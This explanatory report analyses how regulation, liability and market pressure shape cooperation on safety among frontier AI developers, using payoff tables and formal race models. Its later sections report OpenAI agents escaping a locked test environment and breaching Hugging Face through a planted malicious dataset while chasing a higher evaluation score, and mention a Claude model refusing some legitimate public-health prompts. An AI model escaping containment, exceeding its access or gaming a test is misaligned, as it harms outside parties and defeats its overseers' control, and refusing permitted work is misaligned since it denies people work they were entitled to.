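# How Regulation, Liability and Market Pressure Affect Cooperation on Safety Among AI Developers

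## Why can competition leave every AI developer less safe than it would like to be?

AI developers cooperate on safety when each maintains an acceptable level of safety work, expecting its rivals to do the same. The most important developers here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Developers that cooperate can still compete for customers, staff and technical results, as long as they do not test less or release sooner than they themselves think wise. Yet each company may have reasons to test less or release sooner, even when all of them would prefer that nobody did.

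In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, used the economics of product safety to analyse this problem. They argued that the forces that make most products safe are probably weaker for AI, and that competition between developers can weaken them further.

### What safety costs and what speed is worth

Safety work includes testing a system during development, studying its likely effects on society, delaying a release until the evidence is good enough, and sometimes abandoning a project. It takes staff and time that a company could have spent making the system more capable. It can also reduce performance, as with a speed limit on self-driving cars, or revenue, as with a refusal to sell certain facial recognition systems (both examples are from Askell and colleagues).

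Responding to safety problems can slow a developer's work. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Safeguards may also become harder to put in place as models improve. Anthropic (2026) said that it had put its first stricter safeguards in place at "reasonable costs", but that the safeguards it once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

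How much a delay hurts a company depends on the first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching a market or a technical level before rivals. Patents and secrecy can keep an early product ahead, and switching costs, the expense and trouble of changing supplier, can keep users from leaving. An early company can also secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies hurry to stay ahead rather than to reach some final invention, and the pressure lasts as long as several of them are close together.

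Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, those with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but they don't assume that the advantage is large in practice. A company that comes second can build on the leader's research, learn from the leader's customers and wait until the rules are clearer. Some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If that holds for AI, developers gain less from speed and competition puts less pressure on safety.

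Later evidence is mixed on how secure a lead in AI is. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that US developers hold very large groups of users through software integrations, access settings and in-house tests built around one model. It cites an estimate that moving usage to open models, which anyone can download and run, would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. Users who stay are in effect paying to avoid switching. Even so, the same paper calls the switching costs "not insurmountable" once the gap in price and performance grows wide enough. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds a technical reason for staying. A business that has tuned its instructions and safeguards to one model may have to redo that work for another, even if the two score alike on benchmarks. A lead in AI therefore seems to have some value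 but not to be secure, which is roughly the moderate case on which the 2019 argument depends. Neither paper measures whether developers give up safety work to get such a lead.

### Three sources of product safety, and why they are weaker for AI

In most industries, market forces, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to make safe products. Through market forces, companies gain or lose customers, investors and staff who prefer a safer company. Liability law makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Regulation sets rules and penalties for breaking them. Liability applies after the harm (ex post), while safety rules mostly apply before it (ex ante).

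Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they do not generally compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and lost reputation have together made safety failures expensive for the companies themselves. They give reasons to doubt that the same is true for AI.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Few buyers could judge the safety of aviation software by inspecting it, and neural networks are even harder to judge because their own developers struggle to explain their outputs. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor substitute when a failure might be irreversible. Liability works poorly for harms that no court can trace to one company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and for disasters too large for a company or its insurer to pay for. Regulation is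 difficult because officials need a detailed understanding of the technology to write good rules, companies can move to another country, and rules may arrive after the problem has changed. Very fast progress would weaken market forces and liability most, since both depend on learning from harm that has already happened.

This account is out of date on regulation. In 2019 little regulation was aimed at AI, but by 2026 California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic noted. The account's other doubts have held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the scientific evidence, found that developers still hold critical information that outsiders lack, that nobody yet knows whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, and that major legislation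 takes years while the best systems improve from month to month.

Much of this comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are missing from the company's accounts. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger the people in the car, who have an obvious reason to pay for better ones, but they also endanger pedestrians, who bought nothing. The problem is sharper with an AI system that lets users make sexual images of real people without their consent, because the victims are not the customers. A company that prevents such harm pays for the prevention while strangers benefit, so it will tend to spend too little on it unless a law or a public outcry makes the harm the company's own problem.

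### How a race becomes a collective action problem

Externalities would be a problem even with a single developer, and competition adds another. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and first place is worth more than second. If one moves people from safety testing to development, it speeds up and its rivals' chances of winning fall. The rivals can restore their chances by doing the same. Once they all have, the companies are in about the same order as before, but each is about to release a riskier system.

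AI developers face a collective action problem in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Developers cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of safety investment, and defect by falling below it to gain speed or save money. Some collective action problems among companies benefit everyone else. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but helps buyers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, because it harms the public as well as the companies.

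Askell and colleagues present the choice as a payoff table for two companies. Each cell lists Company 1's expected payoff first and Company 2's second.

| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 cooperates** | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ |
| **Company 1 defects** | c₁, c₂ | d₁, d₂ |

Let p be the probability, in Company 1's judgement, that Company 2 will cooperate. Cooperating then pays for Company 1 if

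p × a₁ + (1 − p) × b₁ > p × c₁ + (1 − p) × d₁

which is the same as

p × (a₁ − c₁) > (1 − p) × (d₁ − b₁).

The left side is what Company 1 gains by matching a careful rival instead of undercutting it. The right side is what it loses by staying careful when the rival does not. No value of p satisfies the condition if undercutting a careful rival is more profitable than matching it (c₁ is greater than a₁) and being the only careful company is worse than neglecting safety too (b₁ is less than d₁). If both companies would still do better under mutual care than mutual neglect, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it unless the payoffs change. If matching a careful rival is the better choice, the companies are in an assurance game, where cooperating is better once p reaches a minimum called the trust threshold. Good evidence about what the rival is doing may then be enough for them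 to cooperate.

Five factors make cooperation more attractive, and each corresponds to one term in the condition.

High trust means a larger p. A developer that publishes its safety tests and lets outsiders check them gives its rivals reason to expect it to keep to the standard. Shared upside means a larger a₁. For example, if hospitals buy more AI because no leading model has caused a serious accident, every careful developer sells more.

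Low exposure means that a company loses little by being careful alone (b₁ is not too bad). For example, if governments bought only models that had passed a certain safety test, a developer that paid for the test would not lose those contracts to one that skipped it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives a precedent from electronics. Manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a competitor that kept using lead was little threat to those that had switched.

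Low advantage means a smaller c₁, the benefit a developer gets from cutting corners while others do not. If automated tools reduce a month of safety testing to a day, a developer that skips the tests gains only a day. The benefit is larger when two developers are nearly level, because a small gain in speed can then change who is first.

Shared downside means a lower d₁, the result when everyone defects. One example would be an AI accident that turned the public against the whole industry. The nuclear industry faced a similar backlash after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, and responded by founding its own inspection body. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island for fear of a backlash from the public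 and regulators.

Market forces, liability and regulation all work by changing these payoffs. Askell and colleagues match them to the factors as follows.

| Instrument | What it does | Factors it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Market forces | Customers pay more for safe products and less for unsafe ones | Shared upside, low exposure, low advantage, shared downside |
| Liability law | The prospect of paying damages makes it less profitable to cut safety | Low advantage, shared downside |
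| Regulation | Rules remove the unsafe option, or fines make it more expensive | Low advantage, shared downside |

Only market forces directly reward careful companies as well as punishing careless ones, but they do so only where customers can tell which companies are careful. The solder example suggests that regulation also belongs under low exposure, at least when a company must meet the standard to enter the market. High trust is not in the table, but it is still possible, because a developer that knows its rival faces a heavy fine for defecting has more reason to expect the rival to cooperate.

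### Why repeated dealings help

The payoff table describes a single decision, but developers release one model after another and watch each other. Askell and colleagues expect this repetition to make cooperation easier. A company that defects now may find that its rivals defect next time, which lowers c₁, and a company that cooperates may find that they cooperate in return, which raises a₁. Repetition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. It can also undermine cooperation, because lost trust leads to defection, which destroys more trust, so it helps if companies overlook an occasional lapse.

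A company can retaliate against its rivals or reward them only if it can see what they are doing. That is harder than the table implies, because safety investment comes in degrees, a company may fall short without meaning to, and rivals may disagree about whether it has. Companies must also expect a next round that matters to them. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-off game, in which companies have less reason to protect a good reputation.

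Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a repeated race. They put 338 participants in pairs. In each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

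The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The first pattern is expected from the theory of repeated games, but exploratory findings need to be replicated. The risk in this game also fell on the player who took it, so the experiment did not include the externality of one developer's risk falling on others.

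Developers and their staff now describe their position in much the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that also asked for tools to slow development deliberately, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Earlier that year, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The company attributed the change to a collective action problem. A company that loosens a promise has an interest in blaming its competitors, so this explanation is weaker evidence than a measured cut in safety work would be. The replacement policy still closely follows the payoff table's logic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits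 the company to match or exceed its competitors' overall level of risk reduction for its most capable models, and to delay them if necessary, provided that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety.

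## How large must a penalty or reward be before cooperation pays?

A penalty changes a developer's choice when it exceeds what the developer expects to gain by cutting safety. That gain depends on what the rival does, so the same penalty can be large enough in one situation and too small in another. In the payoff table of Askell and colleagues, cooperating pays when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

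Here p is again the probability that the rival will cooperate, and a to d are the developer's own payoffs from the table.

### A worked example

Suppose two similar developers each expect to earn $6 billion if both are careful and $3 billion if both neglect safety. If only one neglects safety, it gets ahead and earns $7 billion, while the careful one earns nothing. These invented figures give a = 6, b = 0, c = 7 and d = 3.

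Defecting then earns $1 billion more than cooperating if the rival is careful (7 − 6), and $3 billion more if the rival is careless (3 − 0). Greater trust cannot make cooperation the better choice, because the inequality would hold only if p were above 150%. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and earn $3 billion each, although each could have earned $6 billion.

Now suppose a regulator imposes an expected penalty of F billion dollars on any developer that defects. This lowers c to 7 − F and d to 3 − F, so cooperating pays when

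6p > p × (7 − F) + (1 − p) × (3 − F)

which simplifies to

p > (3 − F) / 2.

| Expected penalty F ($ billion) | Gain from defecting if the rival is careful | Gain from defecting if the rival is careless | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | None: defecting always pays |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 3.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | None needed: cooperating always pays |

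A penalty below $1 billion leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. Between $1 billion and $3 billion, it creates an assurance game. With a penalty of $2 billion, the trust threshold is 50%. Above $3 billion, being careful pays whatever the rival does. For any set of payoffs, the penalty has to exceed

p × (c − a) + (1 − p) × (d − b),

the average of the two gains from defecting, weighted by how likely each case is.

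An assurance game has two stable outcomes. With a penalty of $2 billion, two developers will both be careful if they trust each other, and both be careless if each expects the other to be. Ending a race can therefore take a larger penalty than preventing one. Developers that already neglect safety have little reason to trust each other, so only a penalty close to $3 billion will make them careful. Once both are careful and confident that this will last, a little over $1 billion is enough to keep them so. A penalty too small to guarantee cooperation can still help, because more measures can then secure it. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse.

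If the penalty is large enough to make both developers careful, neither pays it, and each earns $6 billion instead of $3 billion. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to want a penalty for its own carelessness, as long as its rival faces the same penalty.

The example assumes that defecting gains more against a careless rival than against a careful one. In some races the reverse could be true. If c were 10 instead of 7, defecting would gain $4 billion against a careful rival and still $3 billion against a careless one. With a penalty of $3.5 billion, each developer would then want to be careful only if the other was not, and the more it trusted its rival to be careful, the more attractive defecting would be. Both would be careful only if the penalty exceeded $4 billion.

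### Fines, rewards and customers

The expected penalty F is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. A developer that defects against a careful rival earns 7 if it isn't caught and 7 minus the fine if it is, so on average it earns 7 − (chance of detection × fine). A $4 billion fine with a 50% chance of detection and a $20 billion fine with a 10% chance both give an expected penalty of $2 billion. Better inspections can therefore substitute for larger fines, at least for a company that cares only about average profit.

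The incentive depends on how much more a careless developer expects to pay than a careful one, so fining careful developers by mistake weakens it. If a regulator fined careless developers 50% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time, a $4 billion fine would make careless developers expect to pay only $1.6 billion more (40% of $4 billion). The trust threshold would then be 70% instead of 50%.

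Customers can have the same effect as a regulator. Suppose that customers worth F leave a careless developer for a careful rival, but stay where they are if both developers behave alike. The careful developer now earns 0 + F against a careless rival, and a careless developer earns 7 − F against a careful one. Cooperating pays when

6p + (1 − p) × F > p × (7 − F) + (1 − p) × 3

and this again simplifies to p > (3 − F) / 2. Customers worth $2 billion therefore produce the same 50% threshold as an expected penalty of $2 billion. One difference is that customers do nothing to two careless developers, which still earn $3 billion each. They can reward care only if somebody offers it.

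*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one way this demand could arise. A provider sells access to its AI model to other businesses, which will pay more for a safer model because they bear costs when it is unsafe. Competition among these businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The main analysis explains why customters might pay for safety, but it has only one provider and so does not include the race between providers.

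A reward of F for every careful developer raises a and b by the same amount and gives the same threshold as a fine, (3 − F) / 2. If both developers cooperate, nobody pays a fine, but a reward of $2 billion each costs its funder $4 billion. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds the same drawback in subsidies, which increase both safety investment and profits but need extra money from the regulator.

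### Where the gain from defecting comes from

The worked example assumes values for the four payoffs, whereas formal models of AI races derive them from features of the race, such as the number of competitors, the time a developer saves by cutting corners and the chance of a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing. If it does not, a disaster leaves every team with 0.

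Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. By cutting safety by a small amount, a team raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but this matters only in the 1/n of cases in which the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when

safety = μ / (e × n)

and teams choose complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

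The model contains no fine, so only the fear of causing a disaster deters a team from cutting corners on safety. That fear is not enough when winning matters a great deal and there are many rivals. Measures that make losing less painful, such as joint projects or shared discoveries, also encourage caution because they reduce the pressure to win.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the two-team case with μ and e equal to 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% when both teams' capabilities are public. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. Openness could still build trust, because the model covers information about how capable rivals are, while information about how careful they are lowers the risk in an assurance game. A disclosure rule could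 reveal both, so its effect may depend on which it reveals more of.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which pairs of developers choose in each of many rounds whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and hold a developer to a speed of 1, while a careless developer moves at a higher speed, s. Each round brings in some revenue, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that is careless throughout loses everything with probability r, and one that is careless half the time faces half that risk. The study simulated a population of 100 players that tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than calculate their best strategy.

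When the prize is close and far outweighs the revenue from each round, two thresholds divide the possible outcomes:

- Developers as a group do better by being careful if r > 1 − 1/s.
- Copying leads them to be careful if r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The thresholds follow from the payoffs. Two careful developers each have an even chance of winning the prize. Two careless ones have the same chance, but they finish s times as fast and keep the prize with probability 1 − r. Two careful developers therefore do better than two careless ones when s × (1 − r) is less than 1. A careless developer that competes with a careful one wins the whole prize, so copying favours carelessness over a much wider range of values.

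If carelessness makes development 50% faster (s = 1.5), the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers are careful without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they end up careless even though they would all be better off if everyone was careful. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Below 33%, developers choose to be careless, and this is also best for them as a group.

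These zones closely match the worked example. Han and colleagues' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 33% and 67%, and an assurance game with a trust threshold above 50% when r is between 67% and 78%. At 78% the threshold is exactly 50%, as it is with the $2 billion penalty. A personal risk of losing everything works like an expected penalty, and it has to be very high before careful behaviour can spread.

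In the model, an inspector may also catch a careless developer and take away that round's revenue. When the prize is close, this makes almost no difference. In one set of simulations, careless players faced a 50% chance of detection in every round, yet carelessness still prevailed throughout the dilemma zone. The prize was 10,000, while the revenue at stake in a round was 4. Extending the punishment to the revenue of all later rounds did not change the result. A fine tied to current sales may therefore be far too small to deter developers racing for a much more valuable prize.

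With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the zone in which developers are voluntarily careful disappears, because a single careless team can win the race.

### When a penalty lowers welfare

Han and colleagues warn against regulating every race, because when the risk is low, developers earn the most by being careless. With s = 1.5 and a risk below 33%, a rule that slows developers down reduces their average earnings by more than it saves them in setbacks. Above 78%, the rule changes nothing, because developers are already careful. The rule raises welfare only in the dilemma zone between these two thresholds.

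When the prize is far off and most of the money comes from each round's sales, detection works well because it takes away the revenue that developers care about. But it can also make developers careful when the group would earn more by taking risks, and less monitoring would then raise welfare. This happens when the risk of disaster is low and the chance of detection is moderate, or when the risk is moderate and the chance of detection is low.

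"Welfare" in this model means the developers' average payoff, so it leaves out people who use AI or suffer from its failures. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also hurts the other developers, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same, but that version still omits harm to the public. Counting that harm would lower the level of risk at which careful development becomes better for society. The finding that regulation can reduce welfare is therefore more convincing for accidents that mainly hurt the company that causes them than for the catastrophic risks that safety rules for frontier developers address.

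Han, Pereira and two other researchers then asked whether rewards avoid this problem. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) models careful developers that can slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows them down. These incentives come from competitors, so the results apply only loosely to government fines and subsidies.

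Punishment usually reduced carelessness more than rewards did. It could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target, and if it was strong enough to stop a careless rival altogether, careful behaviour gained the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. Rewards helped only when they added more to the recipient's speed than they took from the giver's. With s = 1.5, a reward that added 3 to the recipient's speed and took 1.5 from the giver's lowered the risk at which rewarders gained the advantage over careless developers from 78% to 44%.

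When the risk was low, severe punishment that did little harm to the punisher suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties are better once the risk is clearly high. But developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so rewarders stay rare, and public money may have to fund the rewards instead.

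Later work has added regulators to these models. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), for example, adds private regulators that differ in how often they detect careless development.

### When a disaster would hit every developer

In the models of Han and colleagues, the careless developer bears most of the risk. An AI catastrophe could instead ruin every developer, including careful ones. Recent models give conflicting results on whether a danger this large would be enough to deter carelessness.

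Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger loss from a shared catastrophe would not deter two players from racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work. Tan describes the players as states. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same loss if it is unsafe. Each player compares deploying now with letting the other deploy. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

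Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system is safe with a probability of 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. Deploying a system worth V has an expected payoff of 0.8V − 20 − 10, while letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −20. Deploying first is therefore better than waiting when V exceeds 12.5, but its expected payoff is positive only when V exceeds 37.5. Between these values, a player deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls this the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a catastrophe leaves the lower value at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

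A liability that falls only on the player that deploys does not cancel out. If L is the amount it must pay when its system proves unsafe, deploying first is better when

V > (10 + 0.2L) / 0.8.

To protect both players, neither should deploy until V reaches 62.5, where the expected benefit covers the losses of both. This requires a liability L of 200, twice one player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan derives this "double liability rule" for the general case. A smaller liability would still delay deployment, but by less.

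No developer could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. Tan accepts this and proposes that developers put up money before deployment, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This does not quite match the formula, under which the developer pays only if the system is unsafe. If forfeiting the money were certain, a penalty of 40 would have the same effect in the example as an uncertain penalty of 200. A certain penalty can therefore be much smaller, though it would still be very large when the possible harm is global. The required liability would be larger if the rule included everyone's losses, not just those of the two players.

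Sharing the prize is an alternative to raising the penalty. In the same example, with no liability, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would delay deployment until V reached 62.5. Tan recommends using both measures, since a player that expects total dominance may accept even a very large penalty.

The shared loss cancels out only if we assume that when one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If both can stop, they can avoid the loss, so it no longer cancels out. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of going first.

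*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that can adjust their speed at any time. They are in danger whenever the more advanced company's technology is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, both slowing down is an equilibrium, but both racing is not. In an equilibrium, neither company gains by changing course alone. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are equilibria, as in the assurance game created by a penalty of $1 billion to $3 billion. Faster safety research and more patient companies also favour slowing down.

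Which of these accounts applies may depend on whether companies can observe each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot reliably tell whether a rival has stopped, each holds out, hoping the other will stop first. A regulator that can verify who has stopped might therefore achieve as much as one that imposes large fines.

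Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% of a developer's expected payoff, of which 2.5 points come from a better chance of winning the commercial prize. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two-thirds fall on its rivals. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if this reduces the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points (3 × 2.75). Under a rule that set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of 0.25 points.

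The racing developers take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to 6%.

Gan does not include a fine, but the formula implies how large one would need to be. At the common pace, a developer would still gain about 2.7% of its expected payoff for each month sooner it arrived, after allowing for the danger to itself. A charge of that size for each month gained would cancel the incentive to speed up, at least for small changes of pace. Most of the charge would offset the advantage that speed gives in winning the prize. Without that advantage, the developers would slow down almost to the common pace on their own, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%.

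A penalty that bound only one developer would achieve much less. If one of the three adopts the common pace alone, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as under the common rule. If every developer has to use 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, but speed is not limited, the race speeds up and the probability falls only to about 54%.

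### What the models leave out

All these numbers come from models whose most important inputs are assumptions. Nobody has observed the four payoffs of a real frontier developer. Gan took the 75% probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that developers would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows what would happen if developers raced this hard, not that they do. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, no strength of competition produces the assumed race.

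Most of the models also assume that safety work only slows a developer down. When it makes a product more useful or reliable, developers gain less from defecting, so a smaller penalty is enough to offset that gain. But the models mostly count harm to developers and leave out harm to the public, which makes the resulting penalties too small from society's point of view. They also tend to assume that penalties arrive promptly and fall on the right company. Real enforcement can take years, and a company may heavily discount a distant fine or expect to win the race before it has to pay.

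The models' results are more consistent in the direction of effects than in their size. A larger prize for going first increases the penalty needed, whether the prize is modelled as enmity, market share or better odds of commercial leadership. More competitors usually increase it too, although Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. The effect of greater danger is less settled, because it depends on whether only the careless developer bears the danger and whether rivals can stop together.

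People may also respond less sharply to penalties than the formulas predict. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used the same speed advantage, 1.5, as the main example of Han and colleagues. If the thresholds for a short race applied, a maximum risk of 60% would fall in the dilemma zone and one of 90% in the zone where developers are careful voluntarily. Yet participants were about equally careless in both. A model in which players copy more successful players reproduced the overall pattern, but it fit best when earnings influenced behaviour only weakly and chance influenced it strongly. A company with lawyers and financial analysts may calculate more carefully than a participant in an online game, but a regulator that set the expected penalty only slightly above a calculated threshold would be relying on developers to respond more precisely than these participants did.

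## When do customers, investors and staff reward a safer developer?

Customers, investors and staff can reward a careful developer only if they value safety, can recognise it, and can take their money or work elsewhere.

### What buyers need before they can reward safety

A hospital choosing between two AI models will reward the safer one only if it cares about the difference in safety, can tell which model is safer, and can switch to it. Each condition reduces the revenue that a careless developer could lose. Suppose customers who care about safety spend $4 billion with a developer. If $2 billion of that comes from customers who can recognise carelessness, and only $1 billion from customers who can both recognise it and switch, carelessness puts $1 billion at risk. That would not be enough in the earlier worked example, where cooperation could pay only if customers spending more than $1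 billion were ready to leave.

Buyers care most about harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records, but it gains little from safeguards that stop another customer from designing a weapon. Buyers can even see safeguards as defects. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for public health work.

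Safety is harder for buyers to recognise than speed or writing quality, which they can judge by using a model. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may have been unnecessary. Protection against rare disasters is similar. Suppose one developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. Over five years, the riskier developer still has a 95% chance of a clean record, against 99.5% for the safer one, so buyers can learn very little from a clean record. If they pay both developers the same price, the safer one gets no return on what it spends on safety.

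Customers can switch only if they are free to leave and have a better supplier to go to. Many people use a model through an application whose maker chooses the supplier, and the supplier can also end the arrangement. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX acquired. OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor in November 2026. A business that depends on such a tool may worry more about keeping its service running than about which developer tests most carefully.

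### Consumers and business customers

Consumers have the strongest reason to care about safety when a chatbot might hurt them or their children. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of developers by a US non-profit, describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The families allege that chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who then died by suicide. Such lawsuits make the danger public, but users still cannot tell from everyday conversations how a chatbot would respond in a crisis. The lawsuits also don't show whether other users stopped using the chatbots.

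Businesses can do more to reward a safer developer because they have security staff, negotiate contracts and can test a model before they buy it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that more organisations were adopting policies on responsible AI, though progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI itself. Such policies reward careful developers only if they influence which model a business buys. They are also likely to focus on risks to the business and its own customers.

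### Did the attack on Hugging Face cost OpenAI customers or funding?

OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 offers a test because the failure was serious and very public. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, by planting a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its data-processing system. They then gained wider access and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the attack for several days.

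No one appears to have published a count of the customers OpenAI lost because of the attack. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported a cost in the millions of dollars, which would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. In *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), an executive at Presidio, a large technology reseller, called the incident "extremely scary", but that comment doesn't show that any customer cancelled a contract.

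Futurum Group's *So This Is How AIs Attack* cites a regular survey of technology spending in which OpenAI's momentum among businesses had been softening for nearly three years. The attack did not cause this decline, because the July survey took place about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. A better test would compare contract renewals at OpenAI and its rivals before and after the disclosure.

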